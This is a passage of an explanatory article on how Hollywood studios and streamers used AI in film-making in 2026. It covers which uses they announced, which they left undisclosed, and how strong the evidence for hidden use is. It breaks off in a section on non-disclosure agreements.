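# Hollywood studios' undisclosed use of AI in film-making in 2026

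## What did The Economist report, and what counts as undisclosed use of AI?

American film studios and streaming services now use artificial intelligence (AI) at most stages of making a film or series, but mention only some of this use publicly. People in and around the industry have argued since at least 2025 about how much goes unmentioned and why.

On 4 August 2026 The Economist, in *Hollywood is entering its AI era*, described AI as "quietly playing a growing role in every aspect of film-making", including work on screenplays, planning shoots, generating shots and editing the finished film. PYMNTS had given a similar list in March, in *Lights, Camera, Algorithm as AI Joins the Film Crew*, running from concept art and script coverage (summaries that save executives from reading every screenplay) to visual effects and editing. The range of uses is therefore not much in doubt, but the claim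 that AI's role is growing "quietly" is harder to support.

The Economist's one named source for this was Peter Woodbridge, the author of a book on AI and entertainment, who said that many studios take a "don't ask, don't tell" approach. The phrase comes from the rule that let gay Americans serve in the armed forces between 1994 and 2011, provided they kept silent and their commanders did not ask. In the film business, it is unclear who is not asking. It could be audiences and reporters not asking the studios, or studios not asking the companies they hire.

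Woodbridge follows the industry closely, but from outside Hollywood. He runs DreamLab, a creative studio of about fifty people in north-west England, and writes a weekly newsletter on AI in creative work. *Dream Machine* (Woodbridge and O'Hare, 2026), the book that grew out of the newsletter, sorts studios into four camps. The camp nearest to "don't ask, don't tell" comprises studios that "use AI everywhere except where it shows up in the finished work". This describes where they use AI, but not whom they tell about it. Several of the book's examples are people who talked to the press, including a games executive who explained his company's tools and the creator of an Amazon series who disclosed some 350 AI shots. An appendix makes the stronger claim that the creative industries are adopting AI faster than they admit in public. Most of the figures behind that claim count software subscribers,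 visual-effects firms, game developers and screenwriters, and they include little about what film studios tell their audiences.

The Economist also did not name a film whose makers had hidden their use of AI. In its examples, Netflix spoke openly about using AI in documentaries and for a collapsing building in a science-fiction series, and the director Jon Erwin discussed a river he had added to a historical drama. The closest the article came to giving a reason for hiding AI use was an animated series that Amazon MGM approved in May. Its director abandoned it two days later after receiving death threats, but the project's use of AI had been public from the start.

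Two weeks earlier, the news agency AFP had described the same industry in almost opposite terms. In its report, which eNCA ran as *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026), Thomas Urbain wrote that Hollywood was weaving AI into productions "more and more openly". His evidence overlapped heavily with The Economist's. Both reports cited Netflix's purchase of InterPositive, an AI company that the actor Ben Affleck co-founded, as well as Google's investment in the studio A24 and Erwin's film. But AFP also said that the five traditional majors (Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros) had "officially stayed on the sidelines", which brings the two accounts closer.

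Other coverage is similarly split between open and undisclosed use. Axios reported in *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) that Netflix, Peacock and Prime Video were building AI into production and the viewing experience. The producer Cary Woods, arguing for the technology in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* (2026), pointed to Steven Soderbergh discussing the AI video in his own documentary. But industry sources told New York Magazine in 2025 that the major studios were using AI extensively while avoiding disclosure, according to Slashdot's summary, *Hollywood Already Uses Generative AI (And Is Hiding It)*. Albergotti (2026) wrote in *Hollywood shouldn’t fear AI* that executives "may not like to say it out loud".

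The Los Angeles Times searched hundreds of studio job adverts in late June 2026 and found that more than one in ten probably involved AI. Slashdot's *Hollywood Fights AI In Public While Quietly Building It Into Movies* quotes the newspaper's main source, Yoland Yan, whose company ComfyUI helps studios manage AI tools, as saying that "plenty of studios" are hiring for AI but "never talk about it in public". Semafor's shorter retelling, *Hollywood quietly incorporating AI despite public protest*, shortens "plenty of studios" to "studios". The adverts from Universal, Paramount, Warner Bros and Sony suggested AI in marketing, distribution and audience analysis, so AFP's qualification, "on the sidelines", may be roughly right for these four as far as the films themselves go. Disney, like Netflix and Amazon, was hiring for the creative side, so it seems out of place in AFP's list. Still, job adverts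 are public, so a company that posts one is at most being reticent about its use of AI.

So the two descriptions can both be true, of different companies. The Peak said in *Hollywood is on an AI hiring spree* that some studios have been "more upfront than others". To say more, one has to know who does what on a film, which software counts as AI, and what kind of nondisclosure is at issue.

### Who makes a film, and who would know

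A studio pays for a film and sells it. Disney and Warner Bros do this for cinemas and television, while Netflix and Amazon do it for their own streaming services. The studio often leaves the film-making to a production company, which develops the script, hires the director and cast, and runs the shoot. Either company may hire outside companies, called vendors, for dubbing, AI-generated shots or visual effects (VFX). VFX are images that artists create or alter after filming and combine with the camera footage. On Robert Zemeckis's film *Here*, the vendor Metaphysic supplied the AI tool that made Tom Hanks look decades younger. Perkins Coie's *For Hollywood, AI Is a Double-Edged Sword* describes two monitors on the set, one showing the camera's picture and the other showing Hanks at his character's age in real time.

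The distinction between studios and vendors has become less clear. Disney owns the effects house Industrial Light & Magic and the sound company Skywalker Sound, and Netflix now owns InterPositive.

A film passes through development (the script), pre-production (planning and design), the shoot, post-production (editing, effects and sound), and finally marketing and release. Information about AI use has to pass through the companies involved before it reaches the public. Suppose an artist at a vendor uses an image generator to fill in a street behind two actors. The artist may not tell a supervisor, the vendor may not tell the production's effects supervisor, that supervisor may not tell the producer, and so on up to the studio's publicist. This can happen without anyone ordering silence, so a publicist who doesn't mention AI may not know it was used.

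The guilds, as Hollywood calls many of its unions, are outside this chain. The Writers Guild of America (WGA) represents screenwriters, SAG-AFTRA represents performers, the Directors Guild of America (DGA) represents directors, and the Animation Guild represents animation artists. Many crew members belong to IATSE. According to Duke University's guide to AI in film production, IATSE accepts AI as a tool for its members as long as none of them lose their jobs to it. The guilds bargain with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the studios and streamers collectively.

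These parties began to quarrel publicly over AI in 2023, when the WGA and then SAG-AFTRA went on strike. Pay was a large part of the dispute, but both unions also feared that studios would use AI to replace their members. According to Quartz's *Hollywood's AI war cools off* (2026), studios wanted to scan background actors and reuse their likenesses indefinitely, and to feed scripts into AI models. The AMPTP disputed the first point at the time and said its proposal limited the reuse. Some background actors had already stood for full-body scans. BBC's *AI was enemy No. 1 during Hollywood strikes* describes a further grievance, that technology companies had trained their models on creative work without asking the people who made it. The strikes ended that autumn with three-year contracts that permitted AI under conditions. *The Limits of Disruption*, an academic paper on visual-effects labour,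 says the strikes framed generative AI as a threat to human creativity, particularly in the eyes of "above-the-line" workers, the writers, directors and leading actors at the top of a film's budget.

### Which software counts

People disagree about how much AI Hollywood uses partly because the term covers different things. The producer Kathleen Kennedy and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began convening film-makers, executives and technologists in private in November 2023. In its first statement, published in August 2026, the group mainly proposed that the industry stop treating all AI as one thing. Rushfield, who had attended the meetings off the record, wrote in *First Look* (2026) that the term had come to cover everything from "a familiar post-production tool" to a machine-generated performance in place of an actor's.

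The main distinction is between generative AI and assistive machine learning. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, video or sound from a prompt or an example, after training on large collections of existing work. For example, it generated the footage of a collapsing building in Netflix's *The Eternaut*. Assistive machine learning is trained software that does a narrow job on existing footage without inventing a new scene. A typical job is masking, which people used to do by hand and which means tracing an actor's outline in every frame so that an artist can replace the background.

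The difference between assistive and generative tools matters because hardly anyone announces the use of masking software. If failing to disclose assistive tools counted as undisclosed use of AI, the charge would apply to a great many effects films and mean very little. A studio could also exploit a vague definition by describing a generative tool as just another post-production aid.

A single product can be both assistive and generative. Affleck presented InterPositive's software as a way to fix lighting, which is assistive on most readings, and to generate missing shots, which is generative on any. De-ageing is also hard to classify, because the camera records a real performance and the software then produces a face that the actor no longer has. Even a count of titles can depend on the wording. AFP reported Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos as saying that generative AI had played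 a part in roughly 300 titles, mostly in post-production. The Economist, reporting Netflix's figures from the same month, referred more broadly to "AI" but gave a narrower period, with about 300 titles "this year alone".

### Unannounced, concealed and denied use

"Undisclosed" covers behaviour of quite different kinds, and it helps to have separate words for them.

- **Unannounced use** is AI use that a film's makers have not mentioned in public, whatever the reason. They may be embarrassed by it, or think it too dull to mention, or not know about it.
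- **Concealed use** is AI use that someone has taken steps to hide. A studio might forbid a vendor by contract to talk about it, call it something else, or have an artist redraw a generated image so that the final version comes from a human hand.
- **Denied use** is AI use that the makers have said in public did not happen.

Showing that a use of AI was unannounced requires evidence that it took place and a fair search of what the makers have said. Showing that it was concealed requires more, usually a document or a participant willing to describe how the use was hidden. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids a worker or vendor to reveal what they did on a production, does not by itself prove concealment. Film companies routinely use NDAs to protect plots and release plans, so an agreement that happens to cover AI may have had another purpose.

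A denial's scope depends on its wording. After an early reviewer suspected AI in the comedy *Stop! That! Train!*, whose credits include a company called Acme AI, the director Adam Shankman answered that there were "ZERO shots conceived by AI". Duke University's guide to post-production calls the statement carefully worded. It would be consistent with a shot that a person conceived and AI rendered. Shankman also said that human hands had made every shot, which is a broader claim but could still include shots a person made with an AI tool. The film may also have used no AI, in which case there was nothing to disclose.

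Silence alone does not establish any of the three. At least two dozen well-known creative figures did not respond when Vanity Fair (2025) asked about their own use of AI and their views on it. Some of them may use it, but famous people often leave questions unanswered. Viewers' suspicions are not enough either. In November 2026, people at early screenings of a David Fincher film for Netflix complained of changing faces and garbled lines, which Landymore (2026) reported as allegations in *David Fincher’s New Movie Is Apparently Stuffed With AI*. Such flaws can be good grounds for asking the filmmakers, but they do not show which tool made the image or whether anyone meant to hide its use.

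### Disclosed to whom?

So far "public" has meant the audience, but several other parties also want to know about the use of AI, each for its own reasons.

| Who might be told | What they could decide with the information |
|---|---|
| The public | Whether to watch, and how to judge what they see |
| A guild | Whether the studio has kept to its contract |
| An individual artist | Whether to consent, object or ask for payment when a tool copies or alters their face, voice or work |
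| A distributor | Whether the producer has sound chain of title, the documents showing that the producer owns or has licensed every element of the film |
| The US Copyright Office | How much of the film has a human author, and so how much of it copyright can protect |
| Award bodies and festivals | Whether a film or a performance is eligible |

A producer can tell any one of these parties about the use of AI without telling the others. A distributor might receive a full list of generated shots under a confidentiality clause while ticket-buyers hear nothing. Or a director might talk freely about AI in interviews without ever having told the concept artist whose drawings went into the prompt.

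The Disney series *WandaVision* shows how long such a gap can last. Alexandria Rubalcaba and other background actors had to have their faces and bodies scanned while working on it, so they knew about the scans from the start. The series came out in early 2021, but Michigan Public's *Movie extras worry they'll be replaced by AI* (2023) brought Rubalcaba's account to a national audience only in August 2023, during the actors' strike. A scan can be used to make a digital replica, a computer-made copy of a performer's face, body or voice, but an actor cannot tell from being scanned whether the studio will ever put the replica on screen.

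## Which uses of AI do studios acknowledge?

Film companies have acknowledged using AI at almost every stage of production. They give titles and shot counts for visual effects but mostly speak in general terms about planning.

### Planning and shooting

In October 2026 Sung Q Lee, a senior production executive at Netflix, told an audience at the Busan film festival that the company's productions were using AI well before filming began. One use was pre-visualisation, making a rough moving version of a scene so the director can choose camera positions and the crew can see what to build. Lee also mentioned production design and trying out ways to furnish a set. According to The A.V. Club's *You've already ingested AI-generated content, boasts Netflix exec*, Lee did not list the titles. Netflix's Ted Sarandos had already praised AI for pre-visualisation and shot planning in 2025, as Entrepreneur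 reported.

Martin Scorsese also took up AI for pre-visualisation in mid-2026, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. He became an adviser to the AI company Black Forest Labs and argued that because cinema is young, "we have to be open to how it can evolve" (Fortune, 2026). Planning images do not normally reach the screen, so a director who admits to using them gives little cause for complaint to viewers who object to AI pictures in a finished film.

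Most of the acknowledged uses of AI during filming concern the background. On some stages, actors perform in front of a wall of LED screens that shows the scenery. For *The Mandalorian*, the *Star Wars* series that made the method famous, the scenery took months to render in advance. For *The Old Stories: Moses*, a biblical series with Ben Kingsley that reached Amazon's Prime Video in May 2026, AI rendered it in near-real time. This lets a crew change the time of day or add distant figures between takes. Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington*, leads Innovative Dreams, the company behind the technique. He told an AI conference that the team prepared *Moses* in three weeks and shot it in one, without leaving the studio.

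Promise, a new AI studio in Culver City, used a similar method on the horror film *Touch Grass*. Its crew surrounded the actor Tori Thomas with a meadow that a Chinese AI model generated in real time, according to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* (2026). Doug Liman, who directed *The Bourne Identity*, used AI for much more of *Bitcoin*, a feature with Casey Affleck and Gal Gadot. The cast worked on stages owned by Acme Studios, the producer Ryan Kavanaugh's company, while 150 AI specialists supplied the virtual surroundings, including locations and lighting. These details about *Bitcoin* come from Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Variety feature from October 2026.

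### Visual effects and the blue eyes of *Dune*

Effects companies were using machine-learning software for tedious jobs before most people had heard of generative AI. On *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2022), Runway's software sped up rotoscoping, the frame-by-frame tracing that masking requires. According to Duke University's guide to post-production, the film largely escaped criticism for this, perhaps because it came out eight months before ChatGPT.

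In *To what extent is AI being used in movies and TV today?*, the film-data analyst Stephen Follows (2026) looked for named films and series made partly with AI. He found that the tools that worked were mostly "the boring kind". The Australian vendor Rising Sun Pictures used machine learning to blend Anya Taylor-Joy with a younger performer in about 150 shots of *Furiosa* (2024). Wētā FX used a deep-learning system for faces on more than 1,500 shots of *Kingdom of the Planet of the Apes* (2024).

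The best-documented case is *Dune: Part Two* (2024), in which the all-blue eyes of the desert people, the Fremen, appear in about a thousand shots. Paul Lambert, the visual effects supervisor, said in the official production notes that his team used machine learning to colour the eyes, as befores & afters (2024) reported just after the release. The tool was CopyCat, part of Nuke, a widely used program from the software company Foundry. Foundry's *Train Neural Networks to Replicate Effects Using Machine Learning* and fxguide's *CopyCat, inference & machine learning in Nuke* together describe the four steps in which it works.

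1. An artist finishes the effect by hand on a few frames. The software pairs each finished frame with the untouched original. Foundry's manual gives the example of six frames and six hand-drawn masks.
2. The software takes small patches from these pairs and runs each original patch through a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose result depends on millions of adjustable numbers called weights. At first the result looks nothing like the artist's version.
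3. The software measures the error, works out how much each weight contributed to it, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Then it tries again, many times over. If *x* is an original patch, *y* the artist's version and *f* the network, training is a search for the weights that bring *f(x)* as close as possible to *y*.
4. The software saves the weights in a file, and a companion tool applies the trained network to every frame of the shot.

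CopyCat needs only a few frames because its network has so little to learn. It overfits on purpose, meaning that the network fits its examples so closely that it fails on anything new. Its default network has about seven million weights, while ten training patches contain only about two million numbers, so it can fit the examples very closely. Developers usually worry about overfitting, but it does no harm if the network only has to finish the shot the examples came from. Ben Kent, who leads AI research at Foundry, discovered this when he sharpened a blurred shot from his own film with a network trained on eleven small crops, according to Foundry's *CopyCat*. An artist at the effects house Framestore later removed the label from a footballer's shirt by painting four frames and training the network for two hours on a laptop, according to Foundry's *Framestore accelerates their creative process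 using Nuke’s CopyCat*.

The network has no concept of an eye or a shirt, and its results get worse as the footage differs more from the examples. It also copies an artist's mistakes. Dan Ring, then Foundry's head of research, told fxguide that if an artist supplies a poor matte (the finished mask), the tool "will just give you more bad mattes sooner".

For the first *Dune* film, artists had traced the outline, iris, pupil and white of each eye by hand. Lambert reused that work to train a network, cropping it into a set of about 30,000 eyes. Foundry's own product manager, Cherbetji, says in *The untapped potential of ML in VFX* that the set came from 280 earlier shots, while Lambert gives the figures as 260 shots and 30,000 pairs in Puget Systems' *Custom Machine Learning Solves the Impossible for Dune 2*. The network sometimes failed, especially on characters new to the second film. The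 vendor Wylie Co. traced those eyes by hand, and Lambert added the corrected versions to the training set.

Cherbetji reports that 40% of the thousand shots needed no touching up; artists had to correct the rest. The team also trained a network to remove an actor's tattoos, which make-up hid from an ordinary camera but not from the infrared camera used for some scenes.

### Generated footage

Unlike CopyCat, a video generator can produce a shot that no camera recorded. Most video generators are diffusion models. To build one, developers add random noise, like the static on an untuned television, to a very large collection of captioned clips, in amounts from slight to total. They then train a network to estimate the noise in each clip from the noisy clip and its caption.

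To make a new shot, the software starts with a block of pure noise big enough for every frame of a short clip. The network estimates the noise, the software removes a fraction of it, and the cycle repeats, often dozens of times. The early rounds determine the large shapes, such as where a river meets its bank, and the later ones fill in ripples and foam.

The text prompt guides every round. In a common version of the method, the network makes one estimate with the prompt (*a*) and one without it (*b*), and the software uses *b* + *g*(*a* − *b*), where *g* is greater than one. This exaggerates the difference the prompt makes. An artist can also guide the model with pictures, for instance by fixing the first frame, or by supplying filmed footage for part of the image and having the model generate the rest.

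Details mostly stay the same within one short clip, because the network works on all the frames together. They tend to change between clips, because each new shot starts from new noise and a prompt such as "a soldier in a red coat" fits countless soldiers and coats. Reference pictures narrow the possibilities, but a portrait from the front does not show the back of the head. Artists can train the model further on one character or style, which takes time and money. CopyCat treats every frame separately but largely avoids the problem, because the footage already contains the actor's face and clothes.

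The best-known acknowledged examples of generated footage mostly show things that appear once or only at a distance. Generated footage is easiest to use for these because a feature film has to keep details such as a face or a coat the same across scenes.

Netflix used AI to generate the collapse of a building in Buenos Aires in *The Eternaut*, an Argentine series about survivors of a toxic snowfall. Ted Sarandos, the company's co-chief executive, announced this in July 2025 after its quarterly results (Ngo, 2025, *Netflix confirms AI use to produce shows '10x faster'*). He called it the first AI-generated footage in the finished version of a Netflix original. In the same year, Jon Erwin said that AI was used in 73 of the 850 effects shots, or about one in twelve, in *House of David*, his biblical series for Amazon (Allard School of Law, *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to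 life*).

*Young Washington*, which opened in July 2026, combines filmed and AI-generated material. In one scene, George Washington and a companion nearly drown in an icy river. The crew built a 50-foot pool in Ireland, put the actors in it with a raft and artificial ice, and filmed them in close-up. AI tools then extended the water into a river for the wide shots. Erwin described the scene in a Variety interview, which Hiru News republished, and said that AI had augmented about 100 shots in all. He employed five AI artists and named the software they used, including Luma and Amazon's Project Nara.

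Erwin also told Variety about a scene he had failed to film in time. His team later shot two employees of his production company in street clothes, then used AI to put them in British uniforms and on horseback. He used conventional effects to enlarge crowds, and complained that some of the film's critics were blaming AI for shots made without it.

*The American Experiment*, Netflix's five-part documentary series about the American Revolution, has 17 minutes of what Sarandos called AI-enhanced footage, including battle scenes. Viewers cannot tell from the word "enhanced" how much of the picture a model generated. In July 2026, Netflix told shareholders it had also used AI in the Indian thriller *Glory* and the Brazilian series *Brasil 70*, according to *Netflix Used Generative AI in Almost 300 Titles* (Bland, 2026). Across the three productions, AI helped make crowds, battles and wide shots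 that establish the setting.

Steven Soderbergh has been as open as Erwin. He said his documentary about John Lennon contained nine minutes and forty seconds of generated images, and that they made it a better film. He also suggested that the reaction would have been quite different if effects artists had spent two years and $2.5 million making the same images conventionally.

Animation offers a way to stop characters' appearance from drifting between shots. Connie He, a former Pixar storyboard artist, made the short film *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* with Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Her team animated the frames, then enhanced them with custom models trained on the style she wanted, so the artists' drawings determined what each character looked like.

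### Editing, sound and marketing

David Fincher gave the fullest acknowledgement of AI in editing in late November 2026, when he discussed his Netflix film *The Further Mis-Adventures of Cliff Booth*. Early viewers had complained of changing faces. An actor often gives the best performance in one take and speaks the line best in another, and editors used to have to choose between them or bring the actor back to re-record the line. According to Фильм Про's *Финчер раскрыл, как именно использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*, Fincher used AI to combine the picture from one take with the sound from another and adjust the lips to match. Only about 5% of the film needed conventional re-recording. Fincher admitted that a few shots were still imperfect but said he expected to fix them.

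He also said that in future he would like to keep the real sets, costumes and crew but film each scene 20 to 25 times, well below the dozens of takes he is known for. AI would then correct the focus, remove stray hair from an actor's eyes, or make a close-up from footage he already had. He said the results would still be "based on real human beings" (Welch, 2026, *David Fincher Details His Vision for AI Filmmaking*).

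Fincher gave these explanations within a week of the first complaints, so he was partly answering an accusation. Landymore notes that Bloomberg had already reported in March that he was working with tools from InterPositive, Ben Affleck's AI company. *Ted Sarandos Says AI Made Cliff Booth Possible, Not Just Cheaper* (Bryant, 2026) reports that Sarandos told an investor conference on 7 December that AI had only reduced menial technical work on the film and that the film's creative side remained entirely human. Matching an actor's mouth to a line from another take is menial work, but it also changes the performance the actor gave on set.

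The best-known case involving only sound is *The Brutalist* (2024). Its editor, Dávid Jancsó, told an interviewer that AI speech software had made the lead actors' Hungarian sound more authentic. BGR's *How Are Movies Using AI Right Now?* describes the row that his remark set off during the film's awards season. When a film is dubbed into another language, the new voice has to sound right and the actors' lips should match it. Fincher's method deals with the lip movements, though he applied it to lines that his actors had spoken themselves.

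In marketing, it is suppliers who acknowledge using AI. Social Department, a start-up in Los Angeles, uses it to cut old series into scenes for social media. Its founder, Jonathan Verk, told The Economist that AI was particularly useful for turning a wide picture into a tall one that fits a phone. The work has an obvious commercial purpose, because people aged 13 to 54 in eight large markets spend more time on YouTube than on everything from Disney, Fox, Paramount, NBCUniversal and Warner Bros. Discovery combined, according to calculations by the producer Evan Shapiro.

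### How large are the savings?

Most of these announcements included a claim about time or money, and nearly all of those claims came from someone with an interest in making them.

| Production | Stated effect on time or cost | Who stated it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Eternaut* (one scene) | About ten times faster, and cheaper | Sarandos, Netflix |
| *The American Experiment* (17 minutes) | "Twice as fast and at half the cost" | Sarandos, Netflix |
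| *Cliff Booth* | Some of the work would have cost $40 million five years ago | Sarandos, Netflix |
| *Dune: Part Two* (eyes) | Thousands of hours of tracing saved | Foundry, which sells the software |
| *Bitcoin* | Budget of $70 million instead of $200 million | Kavanaugh, whose company supplied the stages |
| *The Gulf of Aden* (South Korea) | About 40% cheaper | Kang Yun-sung, its director |
| Films that mix actors and AI | 20–50% cheaper | The head of Promise |
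| Productions such as Ron Howard's animated film *The Code* | 30–40% cheaper | An executive producer at Obsidian, the AI studio making it |
| *Dear Upstairs Neighbors* | Probably more expensive | He, its director |

The *Cliff Booth* figure comes from Фильм Про's *Тед Сарандос о новых топ-менеджерах, «Хрониках Нарнии» в кинотеатрах и ИИ*, which gives de-ageing as an example of the work Sarandos meant. The figure for *The American Experiment* comes from TVBEurope's *Netflix reveals GenAI used on 300 titles this year*, which quotes Sarandos more fully, including his comparison with "previous options". The rest come from the accounts above.

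Such comparisons are hard to check, because no one made a conventional version of the scene. Sarandos also said that many productions would otherwise have left the shots out because they could not have afforded them or finished them in time. If so, AI increased Netflix's spending on those productions, though the shots may have been good value at half price. Sarandos similarly told investors that Netflix would probably put any savings into more programmes.

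The claim for *Bitcoin* is the largest and the oddest. Kavanaugh says that the budget fell by $130 million from an original $200 million, and that spending on the crew, equipment, locations and the like fell from $130 million to $35 million, which accounts for $95 million of the saving. The other $35 million must have come out of the remaining $70 million of the original budget, which would normally pay for the leading creative people. It is not obvious why an AI background would halve what a film pays its director and stars. The $200 million was also only an estimate of what the film might have cost, so part of the saving could come from an estimate that was too high.

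The short film by He is the only entry in the table that probably cost more because of AI. She was not trying to save money, and Google planned to use what it learned from the project to help later film-makers.

### What the acknowledged uses have in common

Follows gives three reasons why effects companies can talk safely about work like the *Dune* eyes. The software does a job nobody wants, it learns from the company's own images rather than other people's art, and outsiders can easily picture what it does. Foundry uses the second point in its publicity. Cherbetji contrasts CopyCat with generative AI and says that tools like CopyCat raise no ethical or copyright concerns.

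Follows's account fits generated footage less well, because the models that produce it have usually learned from other people's work. Its makers offer different justifications. Erwin told Variety that an icy river was too dangerous even for stunt doubles, and D'Silva (2026), in *Young Washington's Controversial AI Use Explained by Director*, reported that Erwin defended the method as "safe" and "affordable". Netflix emphasizes scenes that a production would otherwise have dropped. In either case, critics cannot easily identify anyone who would have done the work without AI, because no responsible director would have put actors in the icy river and no effects company loses a contract for a shot that the budget had already ruled out.

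The makers also insist that they have not replaced actors. After the screenwriter Paul Schrader called for a film with an AI protagonist, Erwin called working with actors "my line in the sand". But whether AI has replaced actors is less clear in minor roles. The two employees Erwin turned into cavalrymen did work that costumed riders would normally do, and a crew on an AI-driven stage can add background characters that once required extras. The filmmakers behind *Furiosa* and *Cliff Booth* kept their actors but changed parts of their performances.

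These common features reflect what studios are comfortable announcing more than how the industry as a whole uses AI. A producer who used a model to rewrite a script, or to avoid hiring a concept artist, would have no comparable story to tell. Reputation may explain only part of the pattern, though. Crowds and collapsing buildings suit diffusion models because they do not have to look the same in a later shot, so film-makers would probably have started with such scenes even if nobody had objected to AI.

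### Why companies publicise them

Netflix announces its uses of AI largely to investors. Sarandos revealed the *Eternaut* scene after quarterly results, discussed *The American Experiment* on an earnings call in July 2026 and defended *Cliff Booth* at a bank's conference. Gerut (2026) reports in *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* that Netflix's revenue growth had slowed from 16% in the first quarter to 13% in the second, while its spending on content was heading for as much as $20 billion, up from $17.1 billion in 2025. Sarandos promised "more impact for every dollar we spend on our programming", but Netflix's shares fell by as much as 9% on the evening of the call.

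Netflix also had a large purchase to justify. It had bought InterPositive in March 2026, for up to $600 million according to Gerut, or $587 million according to Фильм Про. About four months later, Sarandos told investors that it was still "early days" for results from the deal. By December he could point to *Cliff Booth*, whose famous director had reportedly used InterPositive's tools. That may be one reason he defended the film so readily.

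In June 2026 Google DeepMind invested about $75 million in the studio A24 as part of a research partnership to develop AI tools. The companies were open about the deal, and A24 issued a statement after fans protested. The studio had just had a hit with *Backrooms*, whose director, Kane Parsons, has said that he would make AI disappear if he could.

Many of the other announcements come from companies promoting their own products or services. Foundry features *Dune* on the page that advertises its AI tools, and Puget Systems, which built Lambert's workstation, presents his account beside the machine's specifications and an invitation to talk to its staff. Erwin's Innovative Dreams is a joint venture between his production company and Luma AI, whose software he used on *Young Washington*. The venture repeatedly showed journalists its work during 2026. Liman's openness about *Bitcoin* also brought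 potential customers to Acme Studios, which held meetings with studios and film-makers who wanted to know how it had cut the film's costs. Directors and suppliers who explain how AI made a film cheaper may be addressing other producers.

Amazon and Google have more general reasons to promote AI film-making. Video models need a lot of computing power, which both companies sell, and The Economist suggests that a market in Hollywood could help them recoup their spending on data centres. Amazon also needs film-makers willing to try its tools. It runs a fund for AI projects, through which directors work with Project Nara, and it announced three of these projects at the conference where Erwin spoke about *Moses*. One was *Punky Duck*, the series whose director withdrew after two days, so such publicity can also put film-makers off.

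Disclosure can bring effects artists professional recognition. Foundry says its work on *Dune* earned a nomination from the Visual Effects Society, the profession's main body, and that Warner Bros. and Lambert supported the submission. Warner Bros., a traditional major studio, was therefore willing to help publicise AI in one of its biggest films, at least when the software was used to colour eyes that artists would otherwise have traced by hand.

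## Which uses stay out of public view, and how good is the evidence?

Studios mostly announce the AI used in finished shots, but people who work on films describe many more uses, some from before anyone has bought the script. The fullest account is Lila Shapiro's *Everyone Is Already Using AI (and Hiding It)* (2025), an investigation for New York magazine. According to *The Story*, a podcast that interviewed her about it, she spoke to studio executives, effects artists, writers, actors, directors, and start-ups hoping to work for the studios.

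Her headline claims that everyone uses AI and that they hide it. The subheading makes a weaker claim, that generative video is "more embedded in Hollywood than we may realize". Reporting from 2026 supports the subheading well but the headline only in part.

The table lists the main uses that insiders describe and studios rarely claim. Its last column separates unannounced use from concealed use.

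| Use | Why the public rarely hears of it | Unannounced or concealed? |
|---|---|---|
| Script ideas, drafts and notes | The writer works alone and hands over only the script | Unannounced |
| Art for pitching a film | A producer makes it before any studio is involved | Unannounced |
| Storyboards and concept images | They guide the crew and never reach the screen | Unannounced, but concealed if an illustrator redraws them to disguise their origin |
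| Small effects elements | A vendor makes them under an NDA | Unannounced, unless the NDA was meant to hide AI |
| Fixes to picture and sound | The tools are part of ordinary software, and crews may call them "machine learning" | Unannounced, but concealed if the label is meant to disguise a generative tool |

### Work that never reaches the screen

Doug Shapiro, a media consultant, told Fast Company Middle East that generative AI was being used most often for fairly low-stakes work before and after the shoot. He said a producer pitching a film can now bring concept art made overnight, instead of paying skilled artists to spend twelve weeks on a concept. No studio owns the project at that point, so a studio that later buys it may not know that the art was AI-generated.

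Once a film is under way, storyboards show the planned shots in order, and concept images show how a place, costume or creature should look. The crew works from both when building and filming. An AI-generated picture can therefore influence the look of a whole film without appearing on screen, and the producer can still truthfully say that the finished film contains no AI images.

Kathleen Kennedy's group published a framework in August 2026 to give the industry clearer language about AI, but it largely leaves this work out. The framework, which Rushfield reproduced in full, sorts AI into three forms and suggests that productions might one day use them in their credits. It notes that all three can help with exploring ideas, but then covers only final footage. It also says that people often decide "quickly and informally" when to move a tool from exploration into the finished film. If so,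 some productions may have no record of the decision.

AI use in scriptwriting is even harder to investigate. In February 2026, Janice Min, who runs the Hollywood newsletter company Ankler Media, dared her interviewer on the podcast *Channels* to find a screenwriter facing a blank page who was not also talking to ChatGPT or Claude. No Film School's *Hollywood's AI Secret Is Out, According to Janice Min* quotes the remark. It is weak evidence because nobody can check it, and it covers everything from asking a chatbot for a character's surname to having it write the second act.

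The same article mentions fans who thought they had caught the Duffer brothers, the creators of *Stranger Things*, with ChatGPT open on their computers while making the last season. Some fans blamed ChatGPT for the ending. An open chatbot shows that somebody had access to it, but not what they asked or whether any of its answers ended up in the script.

There is also some evidence that chatbots were not much use for finished dialogue. Matthew Belloni, a former entertainment lawyer who covers Hollywood for the news company Puck, told WIRED in August 2026 that he had once asked ChatGPT for a scene of *The West Wing* set in Donald Trump's White House and found the result "laughably bad". But he ran that test a couple of years before the interview and allowed that the software might have improved, so it helps explain why writers might have avoided AI in 2024 and is weak evidence about 2026.

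### Redrawing the picture

Lila Shapiro's investigation describes a practice closer to hiding the use of AI. Someone on a production generates an image and gives it to an illustrator to redraw, and the production uses the drawing. Anyone who later looks through the film's artwork finds a picture by a named person, and the generated image may survive only in someone's email.

Illustrators have long worked from reference pictures such as photographs and old paintings, and an art director may want a generated image redrawn simply because it is not good enough. Another production might have an image redrawn in the same way to hide where it came from. An outsider who had both the generated image and the redrawn version could establish that the redrawing took place, but not whether it was meant to conceal the use of AI.

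The evidence that studios use AI without disclosing it is reasonably good, because the people describing it have worked on productions and have little to gain from talking. The evidence is much weaker on how often this happens and how often studios intend to hide it. A journalist can protect a source by leaving out the film's title, but readers then can't check the story against the studio's public statements.

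### Contracts, and who may name a film

In the same investigation, Cristóbal Valenzuela, the chief executive of Runway, which makes video-generation software, declined to name films that had used it. An effects artist also could not name films because of non-disclosure agreements.

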